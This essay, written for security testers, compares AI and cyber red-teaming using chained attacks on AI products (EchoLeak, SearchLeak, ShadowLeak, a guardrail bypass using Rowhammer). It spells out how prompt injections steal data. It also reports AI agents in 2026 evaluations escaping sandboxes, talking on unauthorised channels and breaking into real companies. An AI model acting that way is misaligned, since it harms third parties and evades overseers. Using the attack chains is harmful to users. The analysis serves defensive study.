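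Suppose the model team reports 10 weaknesses and the software team reports 12. A manager who reads both reports has 22 findings to consider, but 10 × 12 = 120 pairs that combine a model weakness with a software weakness. Discussing each pair for 15 minutes would take 30 hours in total. There are also 1,200 possible sets of three that include at least one weakness of each kind.

Most of these combinations are useless, because each weakness has to give the attacker something that the next one requires. The teams could shorten the list by recording what an attacker needs to use each weakness and what she gains from it. The picture-loading flaw requires control over the summary's contents, which the hidden instructions provide. A reader who saw both entries together would have a good chance of noticing the connection.

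The injection's 5% success rate offers little protection. If the mail program loads the picture every time, the whole chain also succeeds 5% of the time, so an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

A long chain can fail often if every link is unreliable. Five links that each work 80% of the time would all work together only 33% of the time. But ordinary software tends to do the same thing on every attempt, so adding a software flaw to a prompt injection often doesn't lower the attacker's chance of success. Even if the picture loaded only half the time, 50 tries would give the attacker a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures assume that the tries are independent and that nobody notices the 50 strange emails.

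Counting findings can also understate the problem, because a chain may use features that work as intended. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when connected to Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions to find sensitive information in the inbox and visit a web address containing it. The tool was designed to read mail and open web pages, so a software team could have tested each feature and found nothing to report. The request came from the service's own computers, so the victim's employer might have seen no trace of it. The attack's discoverers reported it in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

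### Untested parts and untested combinations

Leaving a component untested is a different problem from missing an exploit that chains tested components together. Microsoft's outdated video library is an example of an untested component. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a server-side request forgery flaw there that didn't depend on the model doing anything wrong. A conventional security team could have found it alone if the library had been on its list of things to test.

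The same Microsoft team carried out a three-step attack that depended on several parts of a system working together. The testers first used prompt injections in languages with little training text to identify some of the system's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script to run those functions. Finally, they executed the script and extracted private user data.

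Separate teams might have tested every part of that system and still missed how the theft could happen. A model team might have reported that the model reveals the names of functions, which is of little use to an attacker who can't run them. A software team might have confirmed that the product runs scripts, as its designers intended. The danger was that an outsider could influence what the script did. But Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the operation in one sentence and don't mention any earlier tests of the components, so the case illustrates how separate teams could miss a chain but isn't evidence that they did.

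If two teams miss a chain despite having found all its links between them, the owner can fix the problem by having someone read both reports. If both teams missed one of the links, sharing reports won't help. A joint team might do better, because a tester who can make the assistant find a contract but can't yet get it out of the company knows what kind of flaw to look for next.

### Combining attacks on software, hardware and models

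Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, made the most systematic attempt to build such chains. They studied "compound AI systems", which combine several models with databases and other software. They collected 100 research papers on attacks against models and 100 publicly listed vulnerabilities in the software that AI systems use. They sorted the attacks by the harm each could do and what the attacker needed.

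Their classification has three kinds of attacker. A remote attacker can only send requests or add files. A privileged attacker controls part of the system, such as a model's training data or the entries in its database. A hardware attacker can exploit the physical machine, for example by observing its timing or disturbing its memory. An attacker may move up a level, as when a remote attacker uses a software flaw to gain control of a database.

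The framework, also called Cascade, takes a description of the system and the attacker's goal and abilities. A language model suggests attacks from the collection, tries them, and uses the failures to choose others. If no single attack works, the framework tries combinations until one succeeds or time runs out. This could help with the 120 pairs in the email example, because software can try combinations that a manager has no time to discuss.

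The main demonstration is an attack on a chatbot with two protections. The first is a program that rewrites each request, which tends to spoil the exact wording a jailbreak depends on. The second is a guardrail that checks the request while the main model prepares an answer. In a separate test, the guardrail blocked 63% of the harmful requests that a small language model failed to refuse, so an attacker has good reason to bypass it.

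The attack has three steps. First, a software flaw crashes the program that rewrites requests, and because that program is optional, the system passes on the original wording. A memory fault then changes the guardrail's copy of the request so that it looks harmless, while the main model's copy stays the same. Finally, a string of added tokens makes the main model comply. Testing the guardrail alone wouldn't expose this, because the guardrail correctly judges the text it receives, and the usual test assumes that the main model receives the same text.

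Banerjee and colleagues tried three kinds of fault on the guardrail, using 50 harmful requests for the first:

| Effect of the memory fault | How often the guardrail was fooled | Calculated success of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a telltale word, such as "bomb" | 82% | 65–67% |
| Makes the guardrail ignore that word | 72% | 57–59% |
| Makes the guardrail concentrate on a random word | 94% | 75–77% |

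The last column comes from multiplication. The researchers didn't run the whole chain from start to finish and count its successes. They multiplied the chance of causing the fault (b), the chance that it fools the guardrail (g) and the chance that the jailbreak works (j):

P = b × g × j

With the random-word fault and the higher of two values for b, this is 0.993 × 0.94 × 0.82, or about 77%. The researchers measured g and j, but took b from other papers on Rowhammer, an attack that changes bits in one row of a memory chip by repeatedly accessing a neighbouring row. They also left out the step that crashes the rewriting program. If that step worked half the time, the result would fall to about 38%.

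Rowhammer is real, and one of the borrowed figures comes from work on DDR5, a current type of memory. But a high success rate against another target doesn't show that an attacker could change the right part of a guardrail's memory while a request is stored there. Banerjee and colleagues tested the random-word fault because they acknowledge that such precise control is difficult in practice. They also point out that ordinary software bugs can corrupt memory, so an attacker might not need Rowhammer.

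Their attacker also has to run programs on the same physical machine as the guardrail and know how the system is arranged. That may be possible in a shared cloud, but it requires far more access and knowledge than the stranger who emails our user has. The jailbreak requires access to a model's parameters, or a similar model on which to prepare it, and took an average of 123 minutes per request on four graphics processors.

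Some other combinations in *Cascade* are closer to what an outsider might do. In one, a flaw in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI applications, allowed a remote attacker to alter a database through a crafted prompt and plant false information, which the model would later retrieve and repeat. Earlier research on planting falsehoods had assumed that the attacker could already write to the database or to a public source it drew on, but this flaw removes that requirement.

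The paper's summary mentions a second demonstration, in which an attacker tampers with a database so that an AI agent sends private data to a malicious application. Banerjee and colleagues give no success rate for it. They make a good case that software flaws can enable attacks that would look impractical in a model test, but an owner can't tell from their percentages how likely such an attack is.

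### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the one-email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is better evidence because Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, demonstrated it against a real product. The group reported it to Microsoft in January 2025.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the finders' account of the vulnerability. The table lists what each link in the chain contributed.

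| Link | What the attacker gained | Safeguard that failed |
|---|---|---|
| An email whose instructions seemed to address the employee who received it | Influence over Copilot's answer | A classifier that looks for prompt injections |
| A type of link that the filter didn't recognise | A web address containing private data | A filter that removes outside links |
| A picture in place of the link | A request that the browser sends without a click | The same filter, which also missed this type of picture |
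| A Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside addresses | A way for the request to reach the attacker's server | A list of sites from which the browser may load pictures |
| An instruction not to mention the email | Less chance that the employee would become suspicious | Copilot's references to its sources |

The finders started with the goal of getting data out and found these flaws by looking for a way past each obstacle. Their first version worked only if the employee clicked a link. Replacing the link with a picture removed the need for a click, but the browser's list of approved sites blocked the request. They then found a way through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but the employee had to accept an invitation first. They kept searching and found a way through the Teams service, which needed no invitation.

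This search drew on both kinds of expertise. The injection had to influence a language model without alerting a classifier, while the later steps required detailed knowledge of browsers and Microsoft's web services. Ravia, who has worked on both traditional vulnerability research and AI, describes the result as a mixture of traditional and AI vulnerabilities. The case suggests that one person with both kinds of knowledge can be useful, but it doesn't show how two separate teams would have performed.

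Time may also explain the finders' success. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Fortune (2025) that he and his colleagues spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. A product team preparing for a launch might not give its testers that long. Two separate teams with three months might have been more likely to find EchoLeak than a joint team with one week.

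Experts can also disagree about how serious a known chain is. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both entries describe an attack over a network that requires no account and no user action.

Defenders can stop a chained exploit by breaking any necessary link. *EchoLeak*, the academic case study, argues that strictly separating outside emails from internal documents could have blocked the attack at the start. Blocking only the SharePoint route would have achieved little, since the finders had another. An owner who sees the whole chain can look for the link that is hardest to replace, which a team that can see and repair only one link cannot do.

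Microsoft deployed a full fix in May 2025, before the details became public in June, and reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers.

### Later chains in real products

The two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 come closer to showing why the mix of expertise matters. According to OpenAI, CAISI's testers at first thought the product's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker. After more analysis, they combined the flaws with agent hijacking, NIST's term for an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions.

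The resulting chain worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it could have let an attacker remotely control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The testers also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities.

A separate software team might have dismissed those flaws as not exploitable. CAISI's team included people who knew about agent hijacking, and OpenAI credits this mixture of expertise for the discovery. That explanation is plausible, but the same team initially dismissed the flaws, so the discovery also depended on someone returning to a finding that seemed harmless. No team with only one kind of expertise worked under the same conditions, so it is hard to know how much the mixture contributed.

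In June 2026, the security company Varonis published another chain in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) reports that an attacker could use it to steal emails, security codes, meeting details and company files by getting the victim to click one link. The link went to a genuine microsoft.com address, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*.

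The chain needed a weakness in the AI product and two familiar kinds of web flaw. Copilot treated text inside the link as an instruction. A timing flaw in the code that cleans up web content then let the attacker's content through. Finally, the attacker could make Microsoft's search engine, Bing, contact an outside address, which got the data past restrictions on where the page could send requests. TechRadar reports that these flaws could do little harm separately. If that is right, SearchLeak closely matches the invented email example, where each team had a reason to rate its own finding as minor.

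The ratings for SearchLeak are even harder to reconcile than those for EchoLeak. TechRadar says Microsoft rated the flaw 10 out of 10. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) says that Varonis called it critical but that Microsoft scored it 6.5 because the victim had to click. The second account is somewhat more convincing because it gives a reason for the score.

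In both SearchLeak and EchoLeak, an approved Microsoft service carried the data out. The list of approved sites that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing. In hindsight, a tester reading that list might have asked which other sites could also pass requests to an outsider. But SearchLeak affected Copilot's enterprise search, which may have had different restrictions, and finding a usable flaw in Bing would still have taken work. Even so, testers can use a published chain to guide the next test by looking for other ways to perform each step.

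### What testing had come before?

To blame separate testing for these chains, we would need to know who had tested the products, what they had found and whether they had shared it. The companies have published very little of this information.

The available evidence doesn't point to separate testing for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Almost a year before Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, Redmondmag's *Microsoft Trustworthy AI Assurances* (2024) quoted Microsoft as saying that its security and responsible AI teams "closely collaborate" because AI failures don't fall neatly into one category. This general statement doesn't show how anyone tested Copilot, but it does suggest that Microsoft isn't a clear example of the two teams working separately.

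Microsoft also says its own red team tested Microsoft 365 Copilot and that it hired an outside firm, Casaba Security, to test nine versions of Copilot across its office products. Casaba looked for the main language model risks listed by OWASP and for traditional vulnerabilities in the supporting software. Microsoft says it fixed what Casaba found. It doesn't say when the tests took place, but it had published this description by December 2025, about six months before Varonis published SearchLeak. The tests could have come before or after EchoLeak, and Microsoft may not yet have added the code that made SearchLeak possible.

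If Casaba did test the affected features, testing that covered both kinds of weakness still missed a chain. That wouldn't be very surprising, because a firm can check a product against a list of model risks and then a list of software flaws without trying to combine the results. An owner who wants to know about chains has to ask the firm to look for them when agreeing the scope, and should expect the test to take longer.

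OpenAI mentions testing ChatGPT Agent internally, but doesn't say which teams did it or whether they had seen either of the flaws that CAISI used. ShadowLeak also exposed a weakness in the product, but it isn't evidence of how OpenAI had staffed its earlier tests.

We also can't tell from published cases whether joint teams miss a smaller share of chained exploits than separate teams do. An outside company that finds a chain in a famous product has a strong reason to publicise it. When an internal team finds one before launch, the developers fix it and the public may never hear about it. We therefore know about some of the chains that companies missed, but not how many they caught.

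Expert opinion favours testing whole systems. In December 2024, CSET held a workshop with people from universities, government and private companies. Its account of the workshop says that most red-teaming examines models in isolation, which is understandable because testers have limited time. But if an application exchanges data with a weather service or search engine, for example, the account argues that testing the language model alone won't reveal failures in how the parts interact.

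That is informed opinion, and CSET gives no count of exercises or missed chains. It is also more about what teams test than how they are organised. A cyber red team could test the whole email assistant, while a mixed team could test only the model.

### When one weakness is enough

Attackers don't need a chain if a single weakness gives them what they want. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an attack by Weiss and colleagues on encrypted conversations with GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. The sizes of the encrypted messages revealed the length of each token, and an eavesdropper could use those lengths to reconstruct the replies. The model worked as intended, and the companies could fix the problem only by changing how they transmitted its answers.

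This attack needed only one weakness, but finding it required knowledge of both fields. A network specialist would know that the size of a message can reveal information, and a model specialist would know that chatbots often send their answers one token at a time. A comparison of separate and joint teams that counted only chained exploits would miss this benefit of working together.

AgentForger, a vulnerability in OpenAI's tool for building workplace agents, shows how much damage a familiar web flaw can do by itself. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw That Could Let Attackers Forge an AI* reports that the security company Zenity used cross-site request forgery, which makes a user's browser send a request the user didn't intend. An employee who fell for one phishing message could unknowingly launch an agent the attacker controlled. According to SecurityWeek, the agent could use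 services the employee had already authorised, and it took instructions by email and sent back the results.

AgentForger relied on a web flaw that a web security specialist working alone could have found. The attack also needed a deceived employee, so one could call it a chain, but it didn't need a weakness in the model, because the agent was following the instructions in its own settings. Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it by 8 June.

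Separate teams may also be able to anticipate many chains. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted text may produce any output, including any private information it has been given. A software team that applied this rule to the email assistant would treat every summary as something a stranger might have written. It would then rate automatic picture loading as serious, even if it had never spoken to the model team or heard about the 5%.

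Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, offers a similarly simple test. He considers a system dangerous if it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can influence and can send data out. He described EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Anyone with a diagram of the email assistant could have noticed that it met all three conditions.

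An owner can use rules like these to see that a chain is possible, but not to find the flaws that make it work. Copilot already had an injection classifier, a link filter and a list of approved sites, so its designers evidently knew that an attacker might try to send data out. Aim Labs still had to show that each protection could fail. Removing one of the three conditions, for example by stopping the assistant from loading anything from outside the company, may be cheaper than a joint test. The owner has more reason to pay for a joint test if the assistant needs all three conditions to be useful.

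### A comparison that would answer the question

None of these studies or reports compares separate and joint teams on the same system. Such a comparison may exist elsewhere, perhaps inside a company. The public cases can't replace it because the teams differed in time, access and skill as well as organisation.

A good experiment could use several versions of the email assistant. The researchers would plant chains in each one, made of links that look minor separately, along with some serious single weaknesses. They would then recruit model specialists and threat modellers and assign them to groups at random:

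- In the separate groups, two model specialists test the model and two threat modellers test the software. They don't share findings, and a manager reads both reports at the end.
- In the linked groups, the same division applies, but the two pairs write one threat model and exchange findings during the test.
- In the joint groups, all four people plan and carry out the test together.

Every group would need the same tools, access and total hours, including meetings. The manager is included because real companies usually have someone who receives both reports, and without that person separate testing would look worse than it is. People who don't know how a group was organised would then judge whether its final report demonstrates each planted chain.

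The researchers should also count the single weaknesses and false alarms in each report. Joint groups might find more chains but fewer single weaknesses, because they spend more time talking. For every missed chain, the researchers should check whether the group had found all the links. If separate groups usually find the links but fail to connect them, companies can start by having the groups share reports. Sharing reports at the end will do little if the groups usually fail to find a link.

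Such an experiment would take a lot of labour. If separate groups find 30% of the planted chains and joint groups find 60%, the researchers would need about 42 independent results for each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Giving each group four chains to find would reduce the number of groups needed, but not to a quarter, because a skilled group will tend to do well on all four. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between a group's results, each arrangement would need about 17 groups. Comparing just the separate and joint arrangements for one week would then take 136 person-weeks. If the true rates were 30% and 40%, the researchers would need about 356 independent results for each arrangement.

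A company could learn something useful for much less by reusing old reports from separate tests of its products. A model specialist and a threat modeller would spend one day on each set of reports, trying to build working chains from the findings on a copy of the system as it was when tested. For comparison, two threat modellers could spend a day on the same reports without seeing the first pair's results. If both pairs found the same chains, the company would learn that its old tests had needed another day's work, and that it didn't matter much which kind of expert did it.

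## Who makes sure that the test itself is secure?

Testers usually attack a copy of a system to avoid damaging the real one. If the system is an AI agent that can hack, they also have to stop it from attacking anyone else. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reached real companies' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. An outside contractor ran the tests for Anthropic, Google and Meta, while OpenAI used its own environment.

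### Building a place to test an agent

Developers test a model's hacking ability before release to learn which safeguards it needs. They often give it capture-the-flag challenges on a practice network, and turn off some of its usual safeguards that would hide what it can do. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), these tests encourage a model to persist and work around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times.

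Model evaluators can write a good challenge and score it fairly without knowing how to isolate a network. Isolating it is security engineering, and requires a threat model that treats the agent being tested as the attacker. The table divides the main decisions between these two kinds of expertise. The division is a matter of judgement, though several entries reflect rules that Anthropic or OpenAI adopted after the incidents.

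| Decision | Security engineer's part | Model evaluator's part |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Close every connection the test doesn't need, and check that it is closed | Say which connections the task requires |
| Credentials | Keep real passwords and keys out of the agent's reach | Supply fictional ones for the agent to find |
| Scope | Check that no fictional target shares a name or address with a real one | Write the limits into the prompt, and confirm that the agent can solve the task within them |
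| Monitoring | Watch network traffic and accounts | Watch the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is leaving the task |
| Stopping a run | Be able to cut off the whole environment at once | Judge whether odd behaviour is part of the task |

When people carry out an attack, the rules of engagement cover most of these points, and a professional who strayed onto a third party's server would normally stop and call the client. An AI agent may carry on, so the prompt must state the limits and the network must enforce them.

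Checking that a task is solvable belongs among the security decisions because an agent that can't solve its task may look for a way round it. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, when its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks. These made up 22% of the set, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another on an unauthorised channel. A security engineer might not have known that so many tasks had never been solved, but the evaluators' records would have shown it.

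### Three developers and one contractor

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests in an environment run by Irregular, a security firm. Anthropic began reviewing its old tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found the three incidents, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the first two organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything.

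Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and says neither company knew about the open connection. In the most serious incident, the fictional company Irregular had chosen as the target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic lists several checks that could have helped, including testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live. It says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

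The three incidents involved six runs out of the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Failures this rare are easy to miss in a spot check. A random tenth of the transcripts would have had only a 47% chance of including any of the six (1 − 0.9⁶). Before the incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after a test finished.

Meta's case became public in early August, when Fortune (2026) reported that the company had confirmed a story in The Information. Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had then exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. It also said it was still investigating, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Huo (2026) called the statement very brief and vague in *Meta AI breaches external firm during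 security testing sandbox error*.

In Google's case, Gemini got into the systems of three companies in May during a test run by Irregular. Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report. As in Anthropic's most serious incident, a fictional target had the same name as a real company, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended. Google says Gemini stopped by itself in each case, but by then it had already entered somebody else's system, so the isolation had failed.

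ETV Bharat reports that Irregular notified the affected companies in late July. A spokesperson for the firm told the outlet that the same problem had affected other AI companies and that Irregular had fixed all known issues on its side. So the developers appear to have had much the same failure but described the responsibility differently. Meta blamed the contractor's configuration. Anthropic described a misunderstanding to which both sides had contributed. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, talked about changes the testing partner had made to its processes.

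Anthropic's version is the most useful to other developers because it identifies checks that the client could have made. A developer that hires a contractor can still test for itself whether the environment is sealed. None of the three companies has said that the failure happened because model evaluators and security engineers worked separately.

The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) was more critical in a letter about the Meta incident, calling misconfigurations with testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". The senator wants US federal standards for testing, containment requirements and a duty to disclose incidents. That duty might have made Google's case public sooner.

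### OpenAI's own environment

Some press reports also link Irregular to an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. But OpenAI (2026), in its first disclosure on 21 July, described the test as an internal evaluation in its own research environment. Its models got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws, whereas Claude had used a connection that was already open. OpenAI's models compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were involved.

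OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message channel, and cases of forbidden internet access | Evaluations continued |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a hacking evaluation in which agents were using such a channel | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
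| 5 July | Responders found that agents had compromised an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

Responders identified the agents' message channel in June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response in early July didn't know about it or understand what the communication meant. OpenAI acknowledges that weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings and passed them on contributed to the incident.

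OpenAI also writes in the technical report that this sort of behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take people from alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stages of training a model). This is the closest any of the four companies comes to connecting an incident with divided expertise. But OpenAI doesn't say what the team in May or the on-call staff in June knew about models. They may have misread the agents' behaviour, or they may have understood it and had no rule requiring them to stop the run.

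OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The company had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Still, even a weaker monitor might have helped if OpenAI had switched it on.

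### New rules and reassigned engineers

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents, and briefly paused its internal ones. By 31 August it had resumed both under new rules. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices:

- Block internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
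- Have the model try to escape first, under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- State the permitted targets and actions in the prompt.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and end the run if it leaves the agreed scope.

The advice on prompts shows why security engineers need help from people who know models. Evaluators should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the second statement is false, a model may treat the real systems it finds as part of the exercise, as Anthropic says happened for much of these runs.

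Some tests need internet access, so closing the network can't protect them. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's cyber tests, in which the model was supposed to have internet access. For tests like this, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluators to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its scope.

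Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This was part of a company-wide security effort that began in early April, well before Anthropic discovered the incidents. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. But nobody had asked the engineers to check the test environment, and Anthropic admits this gap: "What this work missed was evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all."

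OpenAI's changes deal more directly with who can stop a run. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in every evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under the June approach, a run continued unless somebody had a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also deciding which teams must respond to an incident and who can approve a restart.

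Both companies also changed or broadened their diagnosis. On 30 July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of model alignment. A month later, it described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, including the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. OpenAI concluded that its incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. If these diagnoses are right, better firewalls would solve only part of the problem.

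The public accounts contain much less detail about staffing than about procedures. OpenAI says it redirected staff to security, safety and alignment, but doesn't say how many. Anthropic doesn't break down its figure of 150, or say who at Anthropic or Irregular was responsible for confirming that Irregular's environment was sealed. Neither developer says whether a security engineer had reviewed the evaluations that went wrong. Without those details, another developer can copy the new rules but can't tell how many people it needs to follow them.

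### Evaluators inside the company

Most of what we know about these incidents comes from the companies involved. The main exception is a review of the Hugging Face attack by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Three researchers worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They examined about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment from OpenAI.

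*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) covers only the agents' behaviour in the attack because the agreement with OpenAI limited its scope. The review left out the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, so the review didn't cover the warnings in May, June and early July and can't confirm OpenAI's explanation of why staff let the evaluations continue.

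METR wants companies to log incidents like these systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct these investigations or at least review them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic is planning a METR review of its own incidents and said in July that access to all the transcripts was part of the discussions.

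Developers have also promised outsiders a more regular presence inside their companies. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps, the first being to embed third-party evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match it.

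An embedded evaluator could have seen the alert of 27 June when it arrived, and might have questioned the decision to let the run continue. But the evaluator would have needed access to security alerts as well as model transcripts, and enough security knowledge to understand them. To prevent a case like Anthropic's or Meta's, the evaluator would also need permission to inspect the contractor's environment.

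## Is one combined team better than two linked ones?

A combined team suits an organisation that builds applications on top of models, while two linked teams may do just as well if each has enough specialised work of its own. Nobody has published a trial comparing the two arrangements, so the choice depends on the arguments for each, reports from a few organisations, and how hard it is to get two teams to share their findings.

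### The case for merging

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red teaming, and that both communities would test AI systems better if they saw it that way. A red team's purpose is to imitate real attackers, who take the easiest route, and a team that tests only the model or only the software isn't doing that. Microsoft's experience supports this. Siva Kumar, who founded its AI red team, wrote in SC Media that traditional security exploits "still rule".

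Sinha and colleagues also point out that a system can be insecure even when each of its parts is secure, and that the right controls can secure a system with insecure parts. Suppose the email assistant's model follows hidden instructions 5% of the time. The draft contract may still be safe if the user has to approve all outgoing mail. A model that follows them only 1% of the time may be more dangerous if the mail program loads any picture the model puts in a summary, but a test of the model alone would rate the second product as safer.

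Their last argument is that cyber red teaming already has rules of engagement, disclosure procedures and tools, and they expect that extending these to AI would be easier, faster and cheaper than starting again. Cyber red teams have adapted before, to the internet, cloud services and connected household devices. That record is encouraging, but in each case the testers were attacking software that people had written and could read, which the email assistant's model is not.

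Misaligned AI systems, which act against their developers' intentions, fit the security tradition less well than other risks. Sinha and colleagues note that the software itself becomes the adversary, and they suggest the insider threat, such as a disloyal employee, as the nearest parallel. In 2025 they thought misaligned systems posed very little risk outside artificial scenarios. The Hugging Face attack has made that judgement out of date, and it gives security teams a stronger reason to learn how models behave.

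### The case for keeping AI testing separate

Opponents of merging can argue that security testers' procedures suit models poorly because they assume known attackers and repairable defects. A plan based on what attackers did last year will miss a weakness that appeared with last month's model. If AI testers adopt an older field's procedures while their own field is changing this fast, they may stop looking for failures that those procedures don't cover. Security testers would probably also outnumber AI testers in a merged department, so the department would tend to adopt their ideas about severity.

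*AI Red Teaming: Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security* (Peterson, 2025) makes part of this case. Peterson is a marketing manager at TrojAI, which sells security for AI models, and her article summarises a panel of practitioners. She calls it "inadequate and potentially dangerous" to retrofit existing IT or security teams for AI, because a model's behaviour changes with the conversation, ordinary scanners don't detect contaminated training data, and the work draws on linguistics and psychology as well as security. She says many successful AI red teamers were artists, writers or curious hackers.

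However, the dedicated team she recommends is a mixed one, with security professionals who know AI, data scientists trained in secure development, and people skilled at writing hostile prompts. She disagrees with Sinha and colleagues mostly about whether the team should grow out of the existing security department.

Peterson also says that conventional CVE databases don't capture prompt injection. But two months after her article appeared, EchoLeak, a prompt injection attack on a specific product, had a CVE number. The databases can list attacks like this one, but they still don't cover a model's general tendency to follow instructions from untrusted sources.

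Other proponents of separate structures focus more on disclosure. An early proposal, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), argues that the security field's reporting system has no precedent for judging the impact of a flaw in a machine-learning model, and sets out a parallel framework. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes a reporting system designed for AI flaws, though it starts from the security field's disclosure practice.

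These proposals are reasonable, but they don't require separate testing teams. A mixed team could send its findings to an AI disclosure centre as easily as a team of model specialists could.

Majumdar and colleagues support having a disclosure centre tag each report so that organisations can subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta could follow reports tagged "Llama 3.3", for example, while a government agency followed those tagged as affecting cybersecurity. A tester could then report an attack like the invoice theft once and reach both the model's developer and the security specialists.

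### Does testing the whole system take one team?

Sinha and colleagues argue convincingly that somebody has to test the whole system, but the claim that a single team has to do it needs a separate argument. Two teams can plan one test that runs from the stranger's email to the stolen contract, and combining them doesn't guarantee that they will. Imitating attackers doesn't require a single team either, because criminals also divide work, as when one group steals passwords and sells them to another.

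Sinha and colleagues aren't consistent about how far the merger should go. They write of "the merging of AI and Cyber Red Teams", but they also recommend adding AI expertise to cyber red teams or security expertise to AI red teams. Their evidence better supports adding expertise, which would leave two teams in place. Two teams can also share rules of engagement, disclosure procedures and tools.

The best reason to prefer one team is that people tell close colleagues about half-formed ideas they would never put in a report. A tester who finds a seemingly useless flaw may mention it to a teammate who knows how an attacker could use it. CAISI's testers found their attack chain in ChatGPT Agent by returning to two flaws they had first dismissed, and one team might never have told another about a flaw like that.

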